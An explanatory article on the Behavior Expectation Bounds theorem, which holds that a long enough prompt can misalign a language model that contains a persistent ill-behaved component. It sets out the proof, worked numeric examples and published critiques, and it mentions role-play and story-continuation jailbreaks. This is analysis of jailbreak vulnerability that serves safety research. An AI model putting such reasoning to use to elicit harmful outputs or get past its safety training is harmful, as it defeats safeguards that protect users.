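# Behavior Expectation Bounds: Can a Long Enough Prompt Elicit Any Behavior a Language Model Gives Nonzero Probability?

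## The claim and the probability it rests on

Behavior Expectation Bounds (BEB) is a mathematical framework for studying whether the text a user gives a language model, called a prompt, can undo the model's safety training. Yotam Wolf, Noam Wies, Oshri Avnery and Amnon Shashua of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Yoav Levine of AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company, introduced it in an April 2023 preprint. The framework assigns every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for one kind of behavior, such as politeness. A model's behavior expectation, the quantity that the framework bounds, is the average score of the next sentence the model would produce after a given prompt.

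The central claim is that if a model has any chance of showing a behavior, some prompt will bring it out, and longer prompts can bring it out more reliably. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a precise version of this in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They concluded that any training method that weakens a bad behavior without removing it altogether leaves the model open to attack by prompt.

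The preprint reached its sixth version in June 2024, and the paper appeared that July at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. The abstract exists in two wordings. In one, the proof applies to any behavior of nonzero probability, with no further condition mentioned. In the conference proceedings, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) wrote that the result holds "within the limits of this framework". Those limits are assumptions about the model, and much of the later argument over the theorem is about whether real models satisfy them.

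The claim drew attention because of how language models are trained. A model first learns from a huge body of text, some of which no one would want a chatbot to imitate. Later training, called post-training, makes the model helpful and makes it refuse harmful requests. In 2023 the leading method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer.

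A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a post-trained model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks of that period asked the model to play a malicious character. Another kind, which Wolf and colleagues showed in their conference slides, hides the refused request inside a story that the model has to continue. They regarded such jailbreaks as a large-scale experimental demonstration of their theorem.

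### What "finite probability" means

The abstract states the condition as a "finite probability" of the behavior, where "finite" means nonzero, as it often does in physics. Taken literally, the word would exclude nothing, because every probability is finite, including zero. Wolf and colleagues are more explicit in the introduction, where they describe undesired behaviors that keep a "small but nonzero fraction" of the probability.

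Nonzero probability is a very weak condition. A standard language model gives every possible next word some positive probability, so no sentence has zero probability unless the operator discards unlikely words when sampling. If nonzero probability were all the theorem needed, it would apply to practically every model in use and to every behavior that a sentence can express.

### Texts, prompts and conditioning

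In this setting, a language model is a probability distribution over texts, so each possible text has a probability and the probabilities add up to one. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) uses this definition. In practice, a model works through a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. The probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes that most papers write down this product and leave implicit whether it defines a distribution over finite texts. For instance, a model that never allowed a text to end would give every finite text a probability of zero. This problem does not affect BEB much, because the framework deals with how texts begin and continue.

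Prompting then amounts to conditioning. Out of all the texts that the model might produce, keep those that begin with the prompt, and rescale their probabilities so that they again add up to one. For a prompt x and a continuation y,

P(y | x) = P(text begins with x followed by y) / P(text begins with x).

Prompting a model does not change it, so the numerator and denominator both come from the same distribution as before. The step-by-step description gives the same result. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) writes the probability of a response as a product of next-token probabilities, each of which depends on the prompt and the response so far.

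### Two authors, one text

Suppose one of two authors wrote a text. The rude author insults the reader in 80 percent of sentences and the polite author in 8 percent. Each author writes every sentence independently of the ones before it. Before anyone reads the text, the odds that the rude author wrote it are 1 to 999, or one chance in a thousand.

A machine that produced texts in this way, first picking an author at those odds and then letting that author write the whole text, would have a mixture as its distribution. A mixture is a weighted sum of other distributions, its components. In the notation of BEB,

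P = αP− + (1−α)P+,

where P− is the ill-behaved component (the rude author), P+ is the well-behaved component (the polite author) and α is the prior weight of the ill-behaved component, here 0.001.

Wolf and colleagues motivate the two-component mixture by the way models learn. The training text comes from many sources, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub, each with its own distribution of texts. The weighted sum of these distributions is a mixture with many components, and grouping them into bad and good leaves two. A related idea, that a model holds a repertoire of personas, leads to the same kind of sum.

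The mixture is over whole texts. One component is chosen before the first sentence and generates the entire text, so a prompt can shift the balance between the components even though α never changes. Wolf and colleagues define α as the weight of the ill-behaved component when there is no prompt, while the weight that governs the next sentence depends on everything in the prompt.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new weight. It is simplest in terms of odds:

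posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed text if the rude author wrote it, divided by its probability if the polite author did. The probability of an insult is 80 percent for the rude author and 8 percent for the polite one, so each insult multiplies the odds that the rude author wrote the text by ten. If those odds start at 1 to 999, three insults in a row make them about even, and five make them about 100 to 1.

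| Insults in the prompt | Odds for the rude author | Log odds (nats) | Weight of the rude author | Chance that the next sentence is an insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | 0.1% | 8.1% |
| 1 | about 1 to 100 | −4.60 | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| 2 | about 1 to 10 | −2.30 | 9.1% | 14.6% |
| 3 | about even | 0.00 | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| 4 | about 10 to 1 | 2.30 | 90.9% | 73.5% |
| 5 | about 100 to 1 | 4.61 | 99.0% | 79.3% |

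The last column follows from the weights. After five insults, the next sentence comes from the rude author with probability 0.99 and from the polite author with probability 0.01, which makes an insult 79.3 percent likely. This figure can approach 80 percent but cannot pass it, because the machine contains nothing worse than the rude author. It also rises unevenly. The first insult multiplies the odds of the rude author by ten but raises the chance that the next sentence is an insult only from 8.1 to 8.7 percent, so someone who tested the machine with a single insult would probably conclude that such prompts do nothing.

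The machine needs no separate step to infer the author, because conditioning on the text already includes that update. About 8.07 percent of the machine's texts open with an insult, and about 0.70 percent open with two. Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability that another insult follows an opening insult. The result is 8.7 percent, the same figure as in the table, and the calculation doesn't use Bayes' rule. Any distribution that is a mixture of this kind will respond to prompts as though it were inferring the author.

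Mosteller and Wallace (1963) studied a real case of the two-author problem in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*. They asked whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote twelve disputed *Federalist* papers, essays published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 in support of the proposed US Constitution. They counted ordinary words that both men used at fairly steady but different rates. The best single word for telling them apart was "upon", which occurs about three times per thousand words in Hamilton's writing and about once per six thousand in Madison's.

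One of their illustrations uses nearly the same numbers as the table, in the opposite direction. A reader is sure at 999 to 1 that Hamilton wrote a certain paper of 2,000 words, and then finds the word "also" in it four times. At the rates that Mosteller and Wallace assumed for the illustration, four occurrences have a probability of 0.00158 if Hamilton is the author and 0.0153 if Madison is. The likelihood ratio is about one tenth, and the odds for Hamilton fall to about 100 to 1. (From the full study they concluded that Madison wrote all twelve papers.)

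Mosteller and Wallace also observed that strong enough data outweigh the reader's initial odds, although for data of any given strength, some initial opinion is extreme enough to outweigh the data. A historian is limited to the papers that exist, but someone writing a prompt can keep adding evidence, which is the main reason to expect that a small α gives only limited protection.

### Measuring evidence in nats

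Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the log of the posterior odds is the log of the prior odds plus the log-likelihood ratio. The log-likelihood ratio therefore measures how much evidence a text carries. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. An insult carries ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The prior odds of 1 to 999 put the rude author 6.91 nats behind, so three insults bring the odds to about even.

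Mosteller and Wallace had to treat words as independent to add up the evidence from them. For a text read in order, the sum is exact without that assumption, as long as each sentence's probability is conditioned on the sentences before it. This matters for language models because every sentence they produce depends on what came earlier.

Not every sentence from the rude author is an insult. A civil sentence has a probability of 20 percent from the rude author and 92 percent from the polite one, so it carries −1.53 nats, which is evidence for the polite author. Averaging over what the rude author actually writes gives

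0.8 × 2.30 − 0.2 × 1.53 ≈ 1.54 nats per sentence.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the rude author's distribution from the polite author's. The KL divergence of one distribution from another is the average log-likelihood ratio between them when the text comes from the first. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on which distribution comes first. If the polite author writes the text, the average evidence in the polite author's favor is 1.22 nats per sentence, not 1.54.

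BEB uses the direction in which the ill-behaved component writes the text, because the proof builds its prompt from that component's text. At 1.54 nats per sentence, an ordinary passage by the rude author would need four or five sentences on average to make up the deficit of 6.91, while a prompt made up only of insults needs three. Choosing the sentences can therefore shorten the prompt, so Wolf and colleagues describe the prompt lengths in their theorem as upper bounds.

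### What was at stake

Suppose post-training cuts the rude author's prior weight from one in a thousand to about one in a million. People who use the machine without trying to provoke it will then encounter the rude author much less often, but someone who wants insults only has to put three more of them in the prompt. Another thousandfold cut would require another three. A long enough prompt can offset any reduction that leaves the weight above zero.

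If the claim holds for language models without restriction, post-training that makes bad behavior rare but not impossible cannot make a model safe from prompts. Better training would only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. Wolf and colleagues write on their slides that a model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt". They took this as a reason to look at methods that intervene in a model while it is running, such as activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity as it produces an answer.

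Even the unrestricted claim is only that a prompt exists, and an attacker might not be able to find it. The proof constructs the prompt using text from the ill-behaved component, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that no one has access to that component in a real model. In their experiments, they used a model trained to behave badly as a stand-in. They also note that a limit on prompt length might in theory protect a model whose ill-behaved component has a small enough weight.

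The two-author machine is easy to prompt into insults because one author writes the entire text, the rude author stays equally rude however long the text is, and every insult multiplies the odds that the rude author is writing by ten. A nonzero chance of an insult guarantees none of these properties. What must be true of a language model for the claim to hold?

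## The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that the model contains a component with positive prior weight that stays ill-behaved whatever the prompt. The component's sentences must also provide, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence that they come from it and not from the rest of the model. Wolf and colleagues prove from these conditions that a misaligning prompt exists, and they give a length that is always enough. The proof is short and uses little beyond Bayes' rule and a fact about averages.

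### Scores and expectations

Write B for the behavior score and s′ for the next sentence. The behavior expectation of a distribution P after a prompt s is then

B_P(s) = E[B(s′)], with s′ drawn from P(· | s).

If an insult scores −1 and a civil sentence +1, the rude author in the two-author machine, who writes insults 80 percent of the time, has a behavior expectation of −0.6. The polite author's is +0.84. Before any prompt, the machine's is also about +0.84, because the rude author has so little weight.

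The framework takes B as given and assumes that every sentence has a true score. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is less clear-cut in practice because some behaviors are hard to define and some sentences are ambiguous. The proof requires only that scores stay between −1 and +1, so a different scoring rule within that range would change the numbers but not the argument.

**Definition 1.** Let γ be a number from −1 up to but not including 0. A model P is γ-prompt-misalignable with respect to B if for every ε > 0 there is a prompt s such that

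B_P(s) < γ + ε.

For any margin ε > 0, some prompt brings the model's average score to within ε of γ, or below γ. The prompt may depend on ε, so a smaller margin may require a longer prompt.

### Telling the components apart

**Definition 2.** P− is β-distinguishable from P+ if, for every n ≥ 0,

E[ D_KL( P−(· | s) ‖ P+(· | s) ) ] > β,

where D_KL is the KL divergence and the average runs over texts s of n sentences drawn from P−.

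The formula requires that, after the ill-behaved component has written any number n of sentences, its next sentence gives on average more than β nats of evidence for P− over P+. In the two-author machine, the rude author's next sentence gives 1.54 nats on average for every n, so the condition holds for any β slightly below 1.54.

The preprint states this definition for n > 0, while the conference version includes n = 0. The proof needs n = 0 because the first sentence of the prompt has no text before it. An earlier version of the preprint required the divergence to exceed β after every possible prompt, not just on average over text from P−. The later condition is easier for a model to meet and is still enough for the proof.

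**Definition 5.** A behavior B is α,β,γ-negatively-distinguishable in P if P = αP− + (1−α)P+ with α > 0, if P− is β-distinguishable from P+, and if

sup B_{P−}(s) ≤ γ < 0,

where the supremum, or least upper bound, is over all prompts s.

The supremum condition makes P− persistent, meaning that no prompt can raise the average score of P− above γ, even a prompt that P− would be very unlikely to generate. This is a strong assumption about the model.

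The definition places no condition on the behavior of P+. Before any prompt, the model's expectation is the weighted average αB_{P−} + (1−α)B_{P+}, so if P− scores below the whole model, P+ scores above it, which is all "well-behaved" has to mean here. A model may split in more than one way. For example, it might contain a fairly common component that is mildly rude and a much rarer one that is vicious. If both satisfy the definition, the theorem applies to each with its own α, β and γ.

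### The statement

**Theorem 1.** If B is α,β,γ-negatively-distinguishable in P, then P is γ-prompt-misalignable with respect to B, with a prompt of length

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences, rounded up to a whole number. (The logarithms are natural, and the conference paper numbers the result 3.1.)

The ill-behaved component starts with a deficit of roughly log 1/α nats. Bringing the model's behavior within ε of the component's takes a further log 1/ε nats of evidence, and log 4 is a constant from the proof. Dividing by β converts the total from nats to a number of sentences.

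The method comes from a theory of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, treated the training text as a mixture of hidden tasks and proved that examples of one task in the prompt shift the mixture's weights toward that task. They concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. BEB replaces the task with an ill-behaved component.

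Wies and colleagues assumed that consecutive passages within each component are approximately independent. They needed this to show that the evidence from a randomly drawn set of examples stays close to its average. Theorem 1 requires only that one good prompt exist, so its proof can use the average directly and drop the independence assumption.

### Step 1: some text carries enough evidence

Let s be a text of n sentences, s₁ to sₙ. The chain rule of probability splits the evidence in the whole text into the evidence in each sentence, given the sentences before it:

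log P−(s)/P+(s) = Σ log P−(sᵢ | s₁…sᵢ₋₁)/P+(sᵢ | s₁…sᵢ₋₁).

Now suppose that P− writes the text, and average both sides. Each term on the right averages to the quantity in Definition 2, which exceeds β. There are n terms, so the average evidence in the whole text exceeds βn.

The texts that P− writes cannot all fall below their own average. At least one text of n sentences therefore carries more than βn nats of evidence, which is the same as

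P+(s)/P−(s) < e^(−βn).

This is Lemma 3. To push the ratio below any chosen ε′, it is enough to take n of at least (1/β) log 1/ε′.

### Step 2: the evidence shifts the weight

Start from the rule for conditioning and write both the numerator and the denominator as mixtures:

P(s′ | s) = [αP−(s followed by s′) + (1−α)P+(s followed by s′)] / [αP−(s) + (1−α)P+(s)].

Splitting the fraction gives the preprint's equation 10:

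P(s′ | s) = w·P−(s′ | s) + (1−w)·P+(s′ | s), where w = 1/(1 + R) and R = ((1−α)/α) · P+(s)/P−(s).

The prompted model is again a mixture, with a new weight w on the ill-behaved component. R is the posterior odds that the prompt came from P+ rather than P−. If the prompt is much more probable under P− than P+, R is close to zero and w is close to one.

Lemma 1 expresses this convergence for each possible next sentence s′. The ratio P(s′ | s)/P−(s′ | s) differs from 1 by at most R times the larger of 1 and q, where q is P+(s′ | s)/P−(s′ | s). Dividing equation 10 by P−(s′ | s) shows that the first ratio equals (1 + Rq)/(1 + R). Dropping Rq from the numerator gives a lower bound of 1/(1 + R), which is at least 1 − R. Dropping R from the denominator gives an upper bound of 1 + Rq.

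The behavior B does not appear in the lemma. A prompt that moves the weight to P− moves the model toward everything about P−, including its tone, its vocabulary and any other bad behaviors. An attacker who uses such a prompt elicits B indirectly, by selecting a component that exhibits it.

### Step 3: the weight shifts the behavior

Lemma 2 turns the change in weight into a change in score:

|B_P(s) − B_{P−}(s)| ≤ 2R = 2((1−α)/α) · P+(s)/P−(s).

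Wolf and colleagues obtain this bound by summing the discrepancies in Lemma 1 over all possible next sentences. It also follows more quickly from equation 10. The model's expectation is wB_{P−}(s) + (1−w)B_{P+}(s), so it differs from B_{P−}(s) by (1−w) times the gap between the two components' expectations. Scores run from −1 to +1, so the gap is at most 2, and 1−w equals R/(1 + R), which is at most R. The difference is therefore at most 2R.

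It remains to choose how much evidence to collect. Take a text from Lemma 3 with P+(s)/P−(s) below αε/4. Then 2R is less than ε/2, and

B_P(s) < B_{P−}(s) + ε ≤ γ + ε,

where the last inequality is the supremum condition in Definition 5. By Lemma 3, the text needs at most (1/β) log(4/(αε)) sentences, rounded up, and this is the length in the theorem.

The 4 is larger than necessary. A ratio below αε/2 would keep the difference under ε, so log 2 could replace log 4. Wolf and colleagues omit the constant in their slides. At β = 2, the log 4 term adds only 0.7 of a sentence to the bound.

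The two-author machine shows how loose the bound can be. With α = 0.001, β just under 1.54 and ε = 0.1, the theorem gives 6.9, so some prompt of seven sentences must bring the average score below −0.5. But five insults are enough, since the average score is −0.47 after four and −0.59 after five.

### Why rarity buys so little protection

Take a component with a prior weight of one in a million, α = 10⁻⁶. Suppose that its sentences carry an average of β = 2 nats each and that the target is to come within ε = 0.1 of γ. The bound is

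(13.82 + 2.30 + 1.39)/2 = 8.75,

so nine sentences are enough. A text of nine sentences with 18 nats of evidence multiplies the odds for P− by e¹⁸, or about 66 million. Odds of one to a million become about 66 to 1, which gives the ill-behaved component 98.5 percent of the weight.

If the model is a million times less likely to start out in the ill-behaved component, with α = 10⁻¹², the bound rises to 15.7. The guaranteed prompt grows by seven sentences, to sixteen.

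As with the two authors, each additional sentence multiplies the odds, here typically by e², or about 7.4. Dividing α by k therefore adds (log k)/β sentences, so each halving of α adds about a third of a sentence. The table gives the number of sentences that is always enough for ε = 0.1.

| Prior weight α | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6 | 11 | 106 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9 | 18 | 176 |
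| 10⁻¹² | 16 | 32 | 314 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 30 | 59 | 590 |

Squaring the prior weight α, as each row below 10⁻⁶ does to the row above it, less than doubles the length, while halving β exactly doubles it before rounding. At β = 2, training would have to reduce α to about 10⁻⁸⁶⁷ to raise the bound to a thousand sentences. At β = 0.01, an α of about 0.002 gives the same bound. The length therefore depends far more on how hard P− is to distinguish from P+ than on how rare P− is, provided that β stays fixed as the prompt grows.

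The margin ε also enters through a logarithm. Coming ten times closer to γ costs another 1.15 sentences at β = 2.

### How the score falls as the prompt grows

The same algebra gives a curve. For the prompts that Lemma 3 provides, Wolf and colleagues derive their equation 8:

B_P(s) < 1/(1 + e^(β|s| − log 1/α)),

where |s| is the number of sentences. The right-hand side is a reversed sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near 1 for short prompts, falls through one half at |s| = (log 1/α)/β, and then approaches zero. The center is the length at which evidence of β per sentence has cancelled the initial deficit.

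For α = 10⁻⁶ and β = 2, the center is at 6.9 sentences. The right-hand side is 0.98 after five sentences, 0.86 after six, 0.45 after seven, 0.10 after eight and 0.015 after nine. Most of the fall happens within about three sentences.

The scale of equation 8 differs from the rest of the framework. Wolf and colleagues prove it for a score that is 0 for a bad sentence and 1 for a good one, with an ill-behaved component that always scores 0. The inequality remains true on the scale from −1 to +1, but its right-hand side is always positive, so it cannot show that the average score turns negative. The version for that scale follows from equation 10 in the same way:

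B_P(s) < γ + (1−γ)/(1 + αe^(β|s|)).

This curve starts near +1 and falls to γ. With γ = −1 and the same α and β, its value is −0.80 after eight sentences and −0.97 after nine, so nine is again the first length within 0.1 of γ.

Later models of in-context learning have a similar turning point. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), the turning point is the context length at which accumulated evidence cancels the initial log odds against a hypothesis. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise tracks the log odds of a persona as the context grows. In both models, evidence grows sublinearly with context length, so reaching the turning point takes a longer context.

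Equation 8 describes a family of prompts, one for each length. The averaging argument in step 1 shows that a good text exists at each length, but a longer text need not continue a shorter one. For example, the good text of nine sentences may not begin with the good text of eight. Under the earlier, stricter form of Definition 2, a single prompt could be extended indefinitely, because after any beginning there would be some next sentence carrying more than β nats.

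### Most long texts from the component work

By Theorem 1, at least one misaligning prompt exists. If it were the only one of its length, finding it might be hopeless. Theorem 5 addresses this problem by covering prompts sampled from P− without any selection of sentences.

The evidence in such a text varies from one draw to the next, so the theorem needs a limit on the variation. Wolf and colleagues assume that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio over n sentences is less than nσ², for some fixed σ. The assumption is modeled on the case where sentences are independent and each contributes a variance of σ² to the ratio, which adds up to exactly nσ².

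**Theorem 5.** Under the conditions of Theorem 1 and this limit on the variance, a prompt drawn from P− brings the model's behavior expectation below γ + ε with probability at least 1−δ if its length exceeds both

(2/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) and 4σ²/(β²δ).

The proof requires the drawn text to carry only half the average evidence, βn/2 instead of βn, so the first length is twice the one in Theorem 1. The second length comes from Cantelli's inequality, a general limit on how often a random quantity falls far below its average. The average of the evidence grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation grows at most in proportion to the square root of n. As the text gets longer, it therefore becomes less likely to carry under half the average evidence.

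With α = 10⁻⁶, β = 2, ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, the first length is 17.5 sentences. The second is 20 sentences for a 95 percent chance of success, so a prompt of 21 sentences is enough.

Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with the given variance, so its bound can be very loose for a particular one. For the two-author machine, with α = 0.001 and the same ε and δ, Theorem 5 requires 80 sentences, while direct calculation gives thirteen. A passage of thirteen sentences brings the machine's average score below −0.5 if at least eight of them are insults, and the rude author writes that many 97 percent of the time.

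"Most" here means most texts when each is weighted by its probability under P−. Theorem 5 does not imply that most long prompts misalign a model, and text sampled from P+ would normally increase the weight of P+ in the mixture.

### What the guarantee covers

The behavior expectation covers only the next sentence, so the theorem would still hold if a model produced one bad sentence after the prompt and then apologized. Wolf and colleagues point this out and suggest using a larger unit, such as a paragraph, for misbehavior that takes longer to show. The proof would still work, but α and β would have different values, and the persistent component would have to produce paragraphs that are bad as a whole, not just at the start.

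The guarantee also concerns an average. An expectation of −0.2 could come from a model that always writes mildly bad sentences, or from one that writes a terrible sentence 60 percent of the time and a perfect one otherwise. B_P(s) is the same for both models, even though they differ greatly in how likely they are to cause harm with a single answer.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee behavior worse than that of the component P− itself. As the weight of P− approaches one, the probability of a bad sentence approaches the probability that P− would write one after the same prompt. This is why the two-author machine stops at 80 percent. If P− misbehaves in only a small majority of its sentences, the prompted model may misbehave no more often than that. Theorem 1 is therefore weaker than an informal statement in an early version of the preprint, which had the model showing negative behavior "with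 probability 1".

Theorem 1 gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest misaligning prompt, so it does not rule out one much shorter than this bound. It therefore cannot support the limit on prompt length that Wolf and colleagues suggest as a guardrail. Supporting such a limit would require a bound on the evidence in any one sentence. If no sentence carries more than M nats, then reaching even odds takes at least (1/M) log((1−α)/α) sentences.

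The two-author machine has such a ceiling, because no sentence in it provides more evidence than an insult. But suppose the rude author also has a catchphrase, which appears as one sentence in a hundred of the rude author's text and one in a billion of the polite author's. A single use of it provides 16.1 nats of evidence, enough to turn odds of one to a million for the rude author into ten to one. The bound calculated from average evidence would still require a prompt of several sentences.

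## Why nonzero probability is not enough

"A model has a nonzero probability of bad behavior" could mean three things. It could mean that the model gives some bad sentence a probability above zero, that some prompt makes a bad sentence likely, or that the model contains a persistent component, a part with positive prior weight that stays bad after every prompt. The abstract by Wolf and colleagues doesn't distinguish between these meanings. Their theorem assumes a persistent component and concludes that some prompt makes bad behavior likely, but a reader of the abstract could easily think that a bad sentence only has to be possible.

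Nearly every language model gives every sentence a nonzero probability, because the softmax function, which usually turns the model's scores into token probabilities, never returns zero. But that probability can be tiny. For example, a sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰.

Small artificial models show that bad sentences can be possible after every prompt without any prompt making them likely. They also show that a prompt can make bad sentences very likely even when the model contains no persistent component.

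### Where the premise enters

The persistent component enters the theorem in two places, the mixture over whole texts and the supremum condition in Definition 5.

Comparing the two-author machine with one that picks an author again before every sentence, at the same odds, shows what the mixture adds. Both machines open a text with an insult 8.07 percent of the time, so no test of single unprompted sentences could tell them apart. The original machine opens with two insults in 0.70 percent of texts, and the altered one in 0.65 percent. For five insults, the rates are 0.033 percent and 0.00034 percent, a difference of nearly a hundredfold.

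The theorem depends on this surplus of long runs. After five insults, the original machine writes another with probability 79.3 percent. For the altered machine, the probability is still 8.07 percent, because the earlier sentences don't affect who writes next.

The supremum condition requires that the ill-behaved component never improve. In the simplest case, P− writes only sentences that score −1. The model assigns every text at least α times the probability that P− assigns it, so even without a prompt, the model must have at least an α chance of writing n bad sentences in a row, for any n.

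The theorem follows almost directly from this requirement. The chance of n bad sentences in a row is a product of n factors: the chance that the first sentence is bad, the chance that the second is bad given that the first was, and so on. Suppose α is one in a million. If none of the first 270 factors exceeded 0.95, their product would be less than one in a million, which contradicts the requirement. At least one factor must therefore exceed 0.95, so some prompt of at most 269 bad sentences makes the next sentence bad with probability above 95 percent.

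That argument does not use distinguishability. Adding distinguishability with β = 2 reduces the guaranteed prompt length from 269 sentences to nine, but a misaligning prompt exists in this case because the component is persistent.

### Shah's counterexample

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, criticized an early version of the preprint in an online discussion. Shah wrote that the abstract's claim could not be true in full generality and that the abstract should have hinted at the assumptions. Shah also offered a counterexample to the theorem itself.

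The counterexample is a model that can write three sentences, A, B and C, of which only C is bad. With no prompt, it writes A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. After any prompt, it writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. C can therefore appear only at the start of a text, and no prompt raises its probability above 0.2.

Shah split this model into a P+ that always writes A and a P− that writes C at the start of a text and B from then on. The two never write the same sentence, so the KL divergence between them is infinite and P− is β-distinguishable for every β. With no prompt, P− has a behavior expectation of −1. Shah took this to satisfy Definition 5 with γ = −1. If it did, the theorem would wrongly imply that some prompt brings the whole model's behavior expectation close to −1.

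A commenter named Lukas found the error. The supremum in Definition 5 is taken over all prompts, and after the prompt C, P− writes B, which is a good sentence. P− is bad at the start of a text and good from then on, so it isn't persistent. Shah agreed and attributed the mistake to expecting the definition to require one prompt with a bad result and reading the supremum as an infimum, or greatest lower bound.

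Another flaw in the example is that the split into 0.8 and 0.2 is correct for each sentence separately but not for whole texts. A mixture of Shah's two components could produce only two kinds of text, one that repeats A and one that begins with C and then repeats B. But Shah's model writes A followed by B in 16 percent of texts.

Repairing this flaw shows why the theorem needs the supremum. Suppose a model writes only A in 80 percent of texts, and C followed by endless B in the other 20 percent. This model is a true mixture with perfectly distinguishable components, yet no prompt raises the probability of C above 20 percent. The theorem would therefore be false if Definition 5 required only one prompt after which P− is bad.

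Shah withdrew the counterexample but still did not find the theorem compelling. In Shah's summary, if bad outputs are always possible and a user can always supply more evidence for them, enough evidence will make them probable, and there is little to learn from a proof of that. This summary undersells the theorem by omitting the logarithmic dependence on α, which is why rarity gives so little protection. It also makes the premise sound weaker than it is, because bad outputs can be possible after every prompt even in a model that no prompt can misalign.

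### A model that ignores its prompt

Johannes Treutlein, another AI safety researcher, gave an example of such a model in the same discussion. The model ignores its prompt and draws each sentence from a bad distribution with probability α and from a good one otherwise, as in the altered two-author machine. Bad sentences are always possible and easy to tell from good ones, but no prompt changes their probability. Treutlein meant the example to show that the proof relies mainly on the mixture assumption, not to refute the theorem. The assumption fails here because the model has no component that always writes from the bad distribution.

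This is easy to confirm for texts of unlimited length. Suppose 20 percent of sentences are bad, and bad sentences score −1 while good ones score +1. The running average score then settles at +0.6 in practically every text. A component with a negative γ would produce texts whose average settles below zero. Such texts have a total probability of zero, so no such component can have positive weight.

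Real models have a limited context window, the amount of text that they can process at once, and this changes the answer. Let the window hold L sentences, prompt and answer together. As an illustration, take as P− the model's distribution restricted to texts in which all L sentences are bad. Its weight is 0.2^L, which is tiny but positive, and it scores −1 after every prompt that it could have written. P+ then covers every text with at least one good sentence. Each bad sentence gives slightly more than log 5, or 1.61, nats of evidence for P−, so β can equal log 5. For ε = 0.1, the length in Theorem 1 is

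(L log 5 + log 10 + log 4)/log 5 ≈ L + 2.3 sentences.

A prompt of that length does not fit in the context window, so the theorem, though still true, guarantees nothing about this model. The table shows what happens with a window of ten sentences when the bound requires a prompt of thirteen.

| Bad sentences in the prompt | Weight of P− | Chance that P+ writes a bad sentence next | Chance that the model does |
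|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001% | 20.0% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 20.0% | 20% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 19.4% | 20% |
| 8 | 4% | 16.7% | 20% |
| 9 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

By Bayes' rule, the weight of P− grows fivefold with every bad sentence. But P+ always includes a good sentence somewhere in the window, so its probability of producing a bad one falls as the window fills up. The two changes cancel exactly. A different choice of P− would not help, because the model's average score is +0.6 after every prompt, so any bound that fit in the window would be false.

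By the same construction, every softmax model with a limited window contains a persistent component with some positive weight α, so the existence of that component alone is uninformative. For Theorem 1 to give a prompt that fits in the window, α must be larger than about (4/ε)e^(−βL). In the model that ignores its prompt, α equals e^(−βL), which is 40 times too small. The guarantee is useful only if long runs of bad sentences are much more common than they would be if the model chose each sentence independently.

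### Characters that can change

According to Treutlein, the theorem treats a model as if it infers a hidden variable from the prompt. This variable is either good or bad and, in the theorem, stays fixed for the whole text. Treutlein noted that a model might instead resemble a hidden Markov model, in which the hidden state can change from one sentence to the next. In that case, either the bad component would sometimes have to produce good sentences, or the mixture would not describe the model.

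In a second illustration, a bad character writes only bad sentences and a good character writes only good ones. Between sentences, the bad character switches to the good one with probability 0.05, and the good character switches to the bad one with probability 0.001. If a prompt ends with a bad sentence, the bad character must have written it, so the next sentence is bad with probability 0.95, no matter how many bad sentences came before. No prompt can push the probability of a bad next sentence above 0.95 or the average score below −0.90.

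Neither of the two natural candidates for P− here satisfies the theorem's premise. The first is the set of texts that the bad character begins. These have positive weight, but the character reverts after twenty sentences on average, and once a text has turned good, its next sentence will probably be good too. The second is the set of texts that stay bad throughout, but their weight shrinks toward zero as texts get longer. Even when the bad character writes the first sentence, only 0.6 percent of texts stay bad for a hundred sentences.

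The same kind of switching lowers the maximum chance of an insult in the two-author machine. If the machine switches from the rude author to the polite one with probability 0.05 after each sentence, and from the polite author back to the rude one with probability 0.001, a long run of insults brings the chance of another to 76 percent, compared with 80 percent in the original machine.

A model that fails the theorem's premise may still be very easy to attack. The switching model has no persistent component, yet after a single bad sentence it misbehaves 95 percent of the time. On average, it writes nineteen more bad sentences before it reverts, enough for many harmful answers. Its tendency to recover would matter more in a long conversation.

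The theorem describes such a model better when characters change slowly relative to the length of the window. If the bad character reverted only once in 10,000 sentences and the window held 1,000, the character would usually last for the whole window. It would not strictly satisfy Definition 5, but treating it as persistent would be a good approximation.

### Discounting or skipping evidence

Treutlein also pointed out that the assumption fails if a model can ignore some of the sentences in its prompt. A milder possibility is that the model gives old sentences less weight than recent ones.

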